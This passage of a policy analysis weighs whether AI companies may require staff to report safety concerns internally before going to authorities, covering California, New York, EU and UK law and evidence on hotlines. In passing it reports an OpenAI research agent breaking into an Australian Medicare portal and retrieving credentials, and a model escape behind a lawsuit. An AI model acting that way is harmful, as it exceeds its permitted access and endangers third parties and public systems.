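SB 53 doesn't specify an order of reporting. A company might argue that requiring staff to notify it one day before they write to the Attorney General delays a disclosure but doesn't prevent one. That argument would be weak if the company required staff to exhaust internal channels first, which could keep an employee from the Attorney General for months. Even a one-day notice rule would be hard to enforce, because disciplining someone who had gone straight to the Attorney General would look like retaliation for a protected disclosure.

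An employee who sues needs to show only that her disclosure contributed to the employer's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate and independent reasons. A company would therefore take a risk by writing in a dismissal letter that the employee had failed to report internally first.

#### Breaches of a safety framework

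SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. Only the Attorney General can sue over this, for up to $1 million per violation. If the skipped test was part of that framework, the engineer could report a breach of state law without having to show that the model endangered anyone.

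An Anthropic employee would have to check whether a commitment appears in the Frontier Compliance Framework or only in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). For example, a missed briefing to the Long-Term Benefit Trust would break the RSP but might not break California's law.

She might still have something to report if the company publicly claimed the briefing had taken place. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

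#### The internal channel that the law requires

Large frontier developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The law requires a reasonable process with these features:

- The person who reported gets a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done.
- Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter.
- If the report accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person.

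To use the internal channel, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates a danger or violation. This is a slightly lower standard than the reasonable cause required for protection against retaliation when reporting to the Attorney General. California lawmakers made internal reporting available without requiring employees to try it before going outside.

The monthly update doesn't set a deadline for fixing anything. If a release is ten days away, the first update could arrive almost three weeks after the release.

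#### Staff whom SB 53 leaves out

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the law's narrow coverage. Early drafts protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, but amendments in early September 2025 limited protection to employees in safety roles. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis prepared for lawmakers, confirms that the amendments removed contractors. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told Winshell that they had tried to balance public protection against the companies' worry about trade secrets.

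This criticism seems right about who qualifies, but Winshell goes too far in suggesting that staff are protected only after harm has occurred or if they correctly predict a catastrophe. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so she can be wrong and still be protected. She can also report a breach of the framework before anyone is hurt, with no threshold of deaths or damage. The definition of some critical safety incidents does require actual injury, but SB 53's whistleblower section uses that definition to decide whose jobs qualify.

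California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects employees outside safety roles. In the version published by FindLaw, an employer may not have a policy that prevents any employee from telling a government or law enforcement agency about a suspected violation of state or federal law. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for staff reporting violations of the Act. An interface designer at OpenAI could therefore report a breach of the company's framework directly to the Attorney General, even though SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't cover her.

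The general law is weaker than SB 53's whistleblower section in two respects. It requires a suspected breach of a law or regulation, so it does not cover dangers that involve no such breach. It also has an exception, absent from SB 53's section, for company rules that protect trade secrets.

According to the California Legislature's analysis, business groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had argued that the general law was already enough. They preferred its clear line between legal and illegal conduct, and warned that researchers might disagree about what counts as a substantial danger. Their objection applies mainly to warnings about danger. SB 53 made compliance with safety frameworks a legal duty, so the general law now covers more AI-related violations.

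### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Winshell, the state will rely on its existing whistleblower law to protect AI company staff. That law, section 740 of the New York Labor Law, covers employees, former employees and independent contractors. It protects reports of illegal conduct and of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the person reporting doesn't expect 50 deaths.

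Section 740 does, however, contain an internal-first condition. To have protection for a report to a public body, an employee must first make a good-faith effort to notify the employer and allow a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. The law waives this in five situations:

- There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
- The employee reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment.
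- The conduct could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor.
- The employee reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone.
- The employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

This is stricter than a notice rule, since the employer gets time to act, but looser than an exhaustion requirement. The statute doesn't set a number of days. If the engineer worked in New York, she would have to decide whether the ten days before release give her employer a reasonable opportunity to act, or whether the danger is imminent enough to skip the step. If a court later disagreed with her, she could lose her protection under this law.

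A New York employer could therefore accurately tell staff that they are generally expected under state law to notify the company first. It could not require them to do so before reporting to the SEC, because Rule 21F-17 still applies to those reports.

By contrast, since January 2025 Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who tell a government agency about a substantial and specific danger, without requiring them to tell their employer first. The Act also bars company policies that prevent staff from giving such information to the government.

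### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by early December 2026. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. Lawmakers were still negotiating that bill at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes discussions that mostly concern AI chip exports, so the fate of the whistleblower amendment is uncertain. Any bill that this Congress has not passed by early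 January lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to federal regulators or law enforcement, to Congress, or to people inside the company with authority to deal with the problem. Protection would not depend on reporting to any of these first. The Act does not list journalists or private evaluators as recipients.

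The Act would mainly add protection for warnings about a substantial and specific danger, even where no law forbids the conduct. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have long had this protection. The Act would also cover the contractors whom California left out.

Congress is also considering several broader AI bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three from late 2026, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills, which would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's limits on company policies could remain in force if they passed.

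### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 encourages internal reporting but does not require it. Under Article 7, member states must encourage staff to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach effectively and they see no risk of retaliation. Article 10 lets people report to a competent authority directly or after reporting internally. Under Article 24, an employer can't use a contract or policy to remove these rights.

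Under Germany's implementing law, employers should create incentives for staff to use the internal channel first, but they may not restrict or obstruct external reports. A company could encourage internal reporting by offering a fast reply or an independent investigator, but it could not discipline someone for going to the authority instead.

Article 15 sets the conditions for public disclosure, which OpenAI summarises in its European appendix. A person who justifies going public by a failure to act in time must first have reported to an authority, so an internal report alone is not enough, however badly the company handles it. The authority usually has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. A person can go public at once if there is an imminent or manifest danger, which includes a risk of irreversible damage.

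Since 2 August 2026, the Directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Before then, AI staff had to connect their concern to another area of EU law that the Directive covered, such as product safety or data protection. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. An engineer in Dublin who found that her company had skipped a test could report a suspected breach of the Act directly to the European Commission's AI Office, because the Directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national authorities.

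The Directive defines a breach more broadly than most American laws do, including acts that comply with the wording of EU rules but defeat their object or purpose. A test that a company designed to find nothing might therefore count as a breach. The Directive also covers contractors, former staff and job applicants.

### The United Kingdom

In the UK, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers under a test that becomes more demanding as the audience gets wider.

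1. To report to the employer, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing of a listed kind. The list includes breach of a legal obligation and danger to anyone's health or safety.
2. To report to a "prescribed person", a regulator that the government has named for a particular subject, she must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within its remit and that the information is substantially true.
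3. To tell anyone else, including a journalist, she must also not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Usually she must have already told the employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably believe that her employer would punish her for telling either of them. If the subject has no prescribed person, a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy or conceal the evidence is also enough.

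A worker may disclose an exceptionally serious failure even if she has not reported it before and does not fear punishment or concealment. The disclosure must still be reasonable, and a tribunal must consider whom she told.

A worker can go straight to a prescribed person without telling her employer, and any agreement is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. If she goes to the press, her protection often depends on whom she told first. If she has already told her employer, the tribunal must also consider whether she followed the company's authorised procedure. A London employee of Google DeepMind who ignored a good internal channel and called a newspaper would have a weaker case than one who had used the channel without result.

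Unless the government has prescribed the UK AI Security Institute for the matter in question, a worker who reports to it must meet the test for wider disclosures to be legally protected. Protection could then be as hard to get for contacting the institute, the body best able to understand her evidence, as for contacting a journalist.

### What a company can still require

An AI company can generally make internal reporting part of the job. For instance, it could require evaluation staff to log every skipped test and tell the head of testing. Legal problems begin when the company requires staff to do this before contacting an authority, or asks whether they have already contacted one. Under KBR's approved wording, staff do not have to reveal an external report.

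**Journalists.** Neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law lists the press as a recipient. A San Francisco company can therefore require staff to raise a safety concern internally before giving confidential information to a journalist, or forbid them from giving it to journalists at all. It cannot ban every conversation with the press, because federal labour law lets most non-managerial employees speak publicly about their pay and working conditions. A model's danger to the public would not usually count as a working condition. In the EU and the UK, an absolute ban would conflict with the protections for public disclosure.

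American whistleblower laws give staff little protection for taking confidential material to a private evaluator such as METR, so a company can normally require them to get permission or report internally first. The EU Directive has a similar gap, because a private message to an evaluator is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public. In the UK, if a company's procedure authorises staff to report to an outside body, a report to that body counts as a report to the employer and only has to meet the easiest legal test for protection.

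A government institute is more likely to qualify as an authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce, so it would probably count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, although the Act does not define the term. If so, a covered employee could report a catastrophic danger to it without telling her company. The UK institute is not a federal authority, and it is unclear whether California's general law covers reports to a foreign government.

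When a danger breaks no law, a company in California can require staff to keep concerns about it internal, at least at first, unless the person is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic. Someone who expects a new product to cause a few serious injuries may not be legally protected if she reports it externally and can't identify a law that the company is breaking. UK law would protect her report to the right regulator, because a danger to health or safety is enough. New York law would too, but usually only after she notifies her employer.

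This category may be smaller than it looks, because broad consumer and nuisance laws can apply to unsafe AI development. In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office argued this created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The office also invited anyone with relevant information to contact it directly. If the court accepts the argument, an employee who had foreseen the escape could have reported a violation of state law, and OpenAI could not lawfully have made her report it internally first.

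## Does reporting internally first get problems fixed sooner?

The law lets AI companies require staff to raise some concerns internally first, mainly when staff would otherwise take them to a journalist or an outside evaluator. The best reason for such a requirement is that the people who built a model can usually understand and fix a problem with it faster than anyone outside.

### Context, speed and false alarms

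OpenAI steers safety concerns towards ordinary discussions, arguing that "evaluating, discussing and resolving such concerns can be a high context endeavor".

To judge whether the skipped test the engineer found is a problem, someone has to know whether results from an earlier version of the model still apply and who may approve an exception. The head of testing probably knows both. An official in the attorney general's office would have to ask the company, and would then need help to tell whether the answer made sense.

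The company can also act sooner than an authority can. If the head of testing agrees that the test is missing, the company can run it or postpone the release the same day. An authority first has to read the report, request documents and perhaps go to court. A penalty under SB 53 would not by itself stop a release that is ten days away.

Many worries are also mistaken, and an internal conversation can settle them quickly. If the engineer reports a misunderstanding to an authority instead, officials may spend weeks on it while the company defends something it did properly. Authorities already have many weak reports to sort through. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received about 27,000 tips that year, about 12,000 of them from two people. An internal-first rule probably wouldn't have stopped those two, but it could filter out honest mistakes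 by staff.

These are strong reasons to use an internal channel, but much weaker reasons to require it. Under parallel reporting, the engineer can still ask the head of testing in the morning, and the company can still halt the release that afternoon, even if she has also written to an authority. The requirement helps if she would otherwise have bypassed the company. It also helps if a quick answer would have spared an authority a false alarm, but that justifies a wait of an hour or perhaps a day or two, not a 30-day internal process.

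The argument that internal reporting is faster also assumes the company wants to act quickly. For reports of misconduct, OpenAI aims to reply within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. It sets no such timetable for safety concerns. The compliance team reviews these with relevant experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a board committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. If a senior manager had knowingly approved skipping the test, the engineer might learn only that the right people had made the decision, and possibly not until after the release.

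### Candour inside the company

Another argument for reporting internally first is that it may help staff keep access to the information they need to notice problems. The engineer noticed the omission only because she could read the evaluation logs. A company that expects its staff to go straight to outsiders might restrict those logs to a few people, debate launches in smaller meetings and write less down. Fewer employees would then be able to notice a skipped test. Managers might share more if they could count on a chance to explain themselves before staff went outside.

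This would be a serious drawback, and it is hard to measure because nobody can count the documents that managers decide not to circulate. But an internal-first rule only delays outside reports, so it mainly reassures managers who expect to have a good answer. Those with something to hide would still have reason to restrict access to the logs. Companies also can't remove most of the risk through their own policies, because the law already lets staff take many concerns directly to an authority. The possibility of an outside report may also encourage managers to answer awkward questions properly.

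### Where staff go when they can choose

The effect of an internal-first rule depends on how many people skip the internal channel when they are free to. The three-quarters figure for SEC award recipients comes from a programme that pays people whose information leads to successful enforcement. AIWI words it as "75% of successful cases at the SEC, 2021".

That wording leaves out two qualifications reported by National Law Review. The figure of more than 75% is a share of only the current or former insiders who received awards in fiscal year 2021, and they made up about 60% of recipients. The figure also counts both insiders who had raised the matter internally and those who merely understood that a supervisor or the compliance staff already knew. Jackson Lewis, a law firm, describes the figure the same way.

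The first qualification barely weakens AIWI's point that most insiders start inside, because a person who never worked at the company had no internal channel to skip. The second matters more, because an employee who assumed her boss knew about a fraud, and never mentioned it to anyone, counts the same as a colleague who complained three times. The share who reported internally first could therefore be well below three-quarters. The numbers are also small. Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect In Internal Reporting* reports 108 award recipients that year, which would make about 65 insiders.

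Figures from other years are similar. Crowell & Moring's *2015 SEC Whistleblower Report Highlights Successes and Trends* gives about 80%, again counting people who knew the company was aware. In fiscal year 2019, the SEC reported that seven of its eight award recipients had told their company. The agency has since stopped publishing the share, as JD Supra points out, and its report for 2025 doesn't include it.

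#### Do rewards draw people away from the company?

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in a successful case. If attractive outside routes drew people away from internal reporting, the effect would probably show up in this programme, and some lawyers thought it did. Holland & Knight's *Exponential Growth in SEC Whistleblower Program* (2022) warned that rule changes from December 2020 could encourage people to go to the SEC first. The changes brought the agency's rules into line with the Supreme Court's Somers decision on people who report only internally. Cleary Gottlieb found that the share of successful insiders who had gone to the SEC without reporting internally was higher in 2021 than in earlier years.

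The new rules can hardly explain that change. The SEC pays a whistleblower only after it investigates and completes an enforcement action, so very few people paid by September 2021 could have been reacting to rules from the previous December. There were also so few insiders that a handful of people could change the percentage.

Still, most of these insiders had told their company, or believed it knew, even though they stood to gain large sums from the SEC. But the SEC can also increase an award if the person took part in the company's internal reporting system, so these insiders had a financial reason to start inside even though they were free to go outside. The figures also have no baseline from before the programme began, so they can't show whether rewards reduced internal reporting.

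Figures on award recipients also can't show how well internal reports work, because they probably leave out both people whose managers corrected the accounts within a week and people who gave up after the first reply.

#### A thousand callers in Britain

Advice line records are better evidence of where people first raise concerns, because many callers never reach a regulator. Public Concern at Work's *Whistleblowing*, a 2013 study with the University of Greenwich, used advisers' notes on 1,000 people who called the British charity between August 2009 and December 2010. UK law already allowed them to go straight to the right regulator. By the time they called, 868 had raised their concern at least once. More than half of these had started with their line manager, and four with the media.

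The researchers recorded each attempt to raise a concern separately. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, uses data from the same advice line to study whistleblowing as a series of attempts. Earlier research had mostly treated it as a single decision. The shares below come from Public Concern at Work and exclude cases where the recipient was unknown.

| Attempt | Cases | Inside the organisation | Outside body or media | Trade union |
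|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 849 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Second | 477 | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| Third | 140 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Fourth | 21 | 48% | 48% | 5% |

A rule requiring one internal report first would have redirected at most 72 of the 849 people in the first row, including those who went to a union. A rule requiring people to exhaust internal channels could have affected many more, because 108 people went to an outside body or the media on their second attempt. It would also have required unusual persistence, since 83% of those who had raised a concern had done so only once or twice when they called, although some may have continued afterwards.

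In *Submission to the Call for Evidence on The Whistleblowing Framework*, Vandekerckhove and James (2013) analysed the same cases and thought that far too many people kept trying internally when they should have moved on to a regulator. This is the opposite of the problem an internal-first rule is meant to prevent. They also cited Australian research on public employees, in which 90% of those who reported wrongdoing did so only internally, 7% went outside after trying internally, and 3% went straight outside.

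The exception is Beri and Baker's set of well-known whistleblowers, half of whom reported outside first. A warning about a catastrophic AI risk may have more in common with these cases than with an ordinary complaint. A requirement to report internally first might therefore change little in ordinary cases but more in the few that matter most. Whether that would be an improvement depends on why these whistleblowers went outside first. Some may have had good reasons, such as fear of retaliation.

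### Do internal reports get results?

The British advisers also noted what had happened to the wrongdoing by the time of the call. Vandekerckhove and James compared the outcomes by recipient:

| Outcome of the first report | To someone inside (777 cases) | To a regulator (31 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | 82% | 65% |
| Investigation, with low expectations | 8% | 3% |
| Investigation, with good expectations | 6% | 32% |
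| Wrongdoing stopped | 4% | 0% |

The "expectations" are the caller's own. Vandekerckhove and James conclude that regulators are more effective, because people who went to one were about five times as likely to have an investigation they trusted. Second reports followed much the same pattern. Nothing had happened after 59% of the 54 made to a regulator, compared with 82% of those made internally.

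The last row is the most relevant to the argument about speed, and it gives little support to reporting internally first. Internal reports had stopped the wrongdoing in 32 cases, while first reports to regulators had stopped it in none. But there were only 31 first reports to regulators, and at the employers' success rate about one of them would have succeeded, so the zero is weak evidence that regulators are less effective. On the second attempt, the two routes had the same success rate, just under 4%.

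The comparison is probably unfair to employers. Someone whose manager fixes a problem after one conversation has little reason to phone an advice line, and Public Concern at Work acknowledges that its callers were likely to be in difficulty already. People who go straight to a regulator may also have more serious concerns or better evidence. And the notes don't show who was right. Nearly half the callers described wrongdoing outside their own job, which is easier to misread, so "nothing done" was sometimes the correct response. The charity learned the final outcome in only 62 cases, and in about half of those the wrongdoing eventually stopped.

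#### Two million hotline reports

Evidence from inside companies is more favourable. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two American business professors, obtained records from NAVEX, the outside supplier Anthropic also uses for anonymous reports. Their paper, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, covers nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, from 2004 to 2017 according to Security Magazine. The professors did not see names or the text of the reports. They measured how actively each company used its system by the number of reports, how much information they contained and how often management reviewed them. They then compared this with the company's later legal troubles.

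Companies that used their internal reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) summarises an early version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the system, which is a typical difference between one company and another. The more active company had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over the following three years, it had 6.9% fewer material lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

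This correlation has more than one possible explanation. The professors rule out the possibility that serious problems produced both the reports and the lawsuits, because companies with more reports should then have had more lawsuits. They find it more likely that the reports let management deal with problems early. But good management could produce the same pattern even if the reports had no effect, because a well-run company may both welcome complaints and give people fewer reasons to sue. The study's other results also fit this explanation. The active companies were more profitable, while companies with weak governance or signs of manipulated earnings used their systems less.

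Lawsuits are also an indirect measure of whether anyone fixed a problem. A company can avoid a lawsuit by correcting a fault, and sometimes by paying the person who complained. Neither lawsuits nor settlements measure harm to people who never found out about the fault.

Even if the benefit is real, it supports having a good hotline more than it supports requiring staff to report internally first. The professors did not compare companies that had such a requirement with companies that let staff choose. For much of the period, staff at all these companies could report securities violations straight to the SEC, so any benefit arose alongside that freedom.

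According to the 2018 summary, the professors also found no evidence that companies with active internal systems had more external reports to regulators, so managers who invite concerns don't seem to face more trouble outside as a result. This is only indirect evidence for the argument about candour, because it doesn't show how much confidential information those managers shared with staff.

### From fraud to disputed technical risk

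Almost all of this evidence concerns familiar kinds of wrongdoing. The hotline reports covered matters such as accounting, harassment, workplace safety and theft. In such cases, people usually agree on the rule and argue about what happened. Only 12 of the 1,000 British callers worked in science or technology.

Some AI concerns are similar. For example, whether anybody ran a test that the framework requires can be checked in the logs. The older studies are a reasonable guide to a concern like this. An authority that obtained the logs could probably check the answer without knowing much about the model, so the company's main advantage is that it can get the answer sooner.

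Suppose instead that everyone agrees the company ran the test and the model passed, but the engineer thinks the test was too easy to reveal a dangerous capability. Context is a much stronger reason to report internally first here than in a case of fraud, because the head of testing may know why the team chose that test, which harder ones it tried and how the model performed on them. An official who heard only the engineer's account might badly misjudge the danger.

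But it is also much less clear what would count as fixing the problem. The head of testing could explain the decision fully within an hour and leave the engineer as worried as before. OpenAI warns in its policy that it may not resolve every safety concern to the employee's full satisfaction, because people can disagree in good faith. Appealing again to the people who chose the test would add little. She needs a second opinion from someone who understands the subject and did not make the decision, and only some companies will have someone like that on staff.

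Regulators' advantage in the British study may not carry over to this kind of dispute either. Many of the callers worked in health, care and education, where regulators had long inspected similar institutions. An attorney general's office has no comparable experience of judging whether a capability test was hard enough. If it opened an investigation, it might still have to rely on the company's experts to understand what it found.

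AIWI expects the share of AI staff who report internally first to be at least as high as in the SEC's figures, because regulators often know much less than the companies do. That is plausible but remains a prediction, which AI companies could test with their own records. AIWI has asked them to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how satisfied reporters are with the process. According to AIWI, Anthropic has informally shared some information about the use of its internal reporting system, in a review of its safety framework with METR, and was the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring how the system works.

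## How can an internal-first rule delay, bury or expose a report?

Even if internal reporting works well in most cases, requiring it can be a bad idea, because the requirement matters most when the company handles a report badly. The company may answer too late to be useful, give the report to the people whose decision it criticises, or work out who wrote it before any authority has heard of the problem.

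### Delay

If employees must exhaust internal channels first, the company's timetable determines when they may go outside. OpenAI sets dates only for misconduct reports. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people, discusses the findings with HR and agrees the outcome with a manager. The 30-day update need not contain a result, so an investigator still waiting for an interview on day 29 could write that the interview is pending.

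For AI safety concerns, OpenAI promises to tell anonymous reporters when the review has ended, but doesn't say when it must end. That may be acceptable because OpenAI leaves staff free to go to an authority in the meantime. If another company copied the process but required staff to wait for the review to end before going outside, it could keep an employee from going to an authority by leaving her report open indefinitely.

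The monthly updates that California requires fill part of this gap. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that OpenAI's policy includes the first 30-day update but no monthly ones after it. OpenAI may send them anyway, but staff can't tell from the policy whether it does.

The EU Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, 2019) requires companies with 50 or more workers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Feedback means information about what the company has done or plans to do, and why. A company can therefore meet the deadline by describing a plan or explaining why it has closed the case.

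For the engineer who found the skipped test, ten days before release, these deadlines work out roughly as follows.

| Process | Latest first update or feedback | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Day 30 | 20 |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | No date stated | Unknown |
| California, internal channel | About day 30 | About 20 |
| EU, company | About day 97 | About 87 |
| EU, public authority | About day 90, or 180 in justified cases | About 80, or 170 |

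Companies and authorities can act much sooner than this, and an authority may be as slow as an employer (last row). But the three months that EU law gives a company do much less damage than they would under an internal-first rule, because EU law lets the engineer write to the authority on the first day.

AI companies can make release decisions well within these periods. OpenAI cancelled one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was unreliable, and launched another, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. If an employee had reported on 1 September that there was misconduct in the testing of either model, OpenAI's policy would have allowed it to send her first update on 1 October, after both decisions.

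California sets shorter deadlines for companies' own reports. Under SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, a frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. A skipped test isn't a critical safety incident. But if an employee knew about a critical safety incident, a 30-day internal process would delay her outside report for twice as long as the 15 days the company has.

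#### The Medicare portal

Information can also stay inside a company when the company already knows it and nobody needs to report it. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days later.

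Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts from the break-in, but OpenAI does not seem to have known about it for almost the first eight weeks. The delay over the last four weeks is harder to defend. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at an Australian parliamentary inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

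OpenAI may have wanted to establish the facts before it sent the email. If so, four weeks weren't enough, because its security team said in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. On 29 September the company wrote that the model had retrieved credentials, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*.

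A company can have good reasons to delay publishing an incident. Tom's Hardware describes an OpenAI disclosure framework, published six days after the email, that puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track". If OpenAI had published the fault in the portal before anyone fixed it, other people could have exploited it, but that risk is no reason to delay telling the portal's owner.

This was not a staff report, and there is no sign that an employee wanted to warn Australia and couldn't. But under an internal-first rule, such an employee would have had to tell her managers something the company's own security team had already written down, then wait for a decision the managers were already putting off.

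The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips, and staff first saw the email about a day and a half later. They confirmed the fault on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September. An employee who wrote to the same inbox might have waited longer, since officials would have had less reason to believe her than to believe OpenAI's security team. But the government closed the portal within six days of OpenAI's email, so if it had received an email in mid-August, it might have closed the portal about four weeks earlier.

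### Burial

A company can answer a report on time and still bury it if the people who judge the report have a stake in the outcome.

OpenAI's 2024 policy gave a large role to the company's lawyers, whose duty is to protect the company. The new policy gives the central role to the Compliance team, which AIWI considers an improvement. But AIWI could not tell from the new policy how independent Compliance is of the legal department, HR and the executives, or whether the experts it consults on safety concerns come from inside the company.

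An independent review is harder to arrange at an AI company than in an ordinary fraud case, because only a few people may understand a particular capability test, and most of them probably designed it, ran it or had a say in exceptions to it. In the engineer's case, the obvious expert is the head of testing. If they approved the omission, Compliance would be asking them to judge their own decision.

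OpenAI's policy allows the review to end at that point, even if Compliance and the experts haven't decided whether the model is safe, as long as they conclude that the concern is about "a business or policy decision" that people have made or are making "with appropriate stakeholder involvement".

This makes sense because a compliance team can't repeat every technical argument, and a company that reopened a launch decision whenever a researcher objected would find it hard to launch anything. The provision suits a dispute about how difficult a test should be, where informed people can disagree, but it is a poor fit for the skipped test. If senior managers had all met and agreed to ignore a test that the company's published framework requires, the breach would be worse because the right people were present.

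Her report therefore gets a formal investigation if OpenAI treats it as misconduct, but not if OpenAI treats it as a safety concern. That choice depends on whether somebody skipped the test on purpose, and someone has to investigate to find that out.

#### When the leadership made the decision

AIWI found no right to appeal an outcome in OpenAI's policy, no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and no separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders. The committee hears about a safety concern only if Compliance and the experts decide to pass it on. OpenAI's check for conflicts of interest may keep executives away from misconduct reports about themselves, but the written process for safety concerns doesn't mention such a check. AIWI adds that OpenAI may have safeguards that aren't in the policy.

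Under an exhaustion requirement, an employee with no internal appeal would have fewer steps to complete, so she could go outside sooner once Compliance had closed her case. A company that added an appeal to make its process fairer would also lengthen the wait, unless it let staff go to an authority while the appeal was running.

Anthropic's December 2025 policy dealt with the simplest conflict of interest by sending reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the president. This helps when only the officer is at fault, but much less when the officer and the president made the reported decision together, because either one would be reviewing their own decision.

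The quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires for officers and directors are a better safeguard in that situation. AIWI notes that OpenAI doesn't mention them in its policy, though the law applies to OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The summaries make a report harder to bury, because directors who had no part in the decision will learn that somebody objected. But the person who writes the summary can reduce ten pages of evidence to one line. And if the engineer reported just after a summary was sent, the directors might not hear about her concern for almost three months.

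#### What happens to the evidence

An early internal report can also weaken a later external one. Once the engineer has asked about the missing test, the head of testing could write a memo giving reasons for an exception. An official who looked into it a month later might take the memo for a properly documented decision, unless they noticed that it was written after the engineer's question. Inventing a justification would be much riskier if an authority already had her account.

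The company might also claim legal privilege over its discussions of her report, which would let it withhold them from a court or an investigator. AIWI criticises OpenAI for not ruling this out, and thinks such a claim could hurt staff who sue over retaliation. She would then know only what the company chose to tell her about how it had handled her report.

### Exposure

Leaving the engineer's name off the report would do little to hide her, since only about seven people can read the logs. If she mentions an entry that only people on a certain project would have opened, and three of the seven work on that project, the chance of guessing the author correctly rises from one in seven to one in three. If she also asked the head of testing about the omission last week, the head of testing can probably guess who wrote the report.

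Leaving out details can help an anonymous reporter hide her identity, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that has too little detail. Compliance may send her questions through the Integrity Line or ask to meet her, though she can refuse. Each answer makes the report more useful but also makes her easier to recognise. This risk is greater for technical concerns than for most others, because the detail that proves the fault may concern something only two people have worked on.

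Reporting software hides only some of the evidence that could identify who made a report. Even without metadata from the reporting line, a company can keep records of who opened a confidential file and compare them with the date of the report. It can also ask to see people's devices. In September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones while investigating a suspected leak, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

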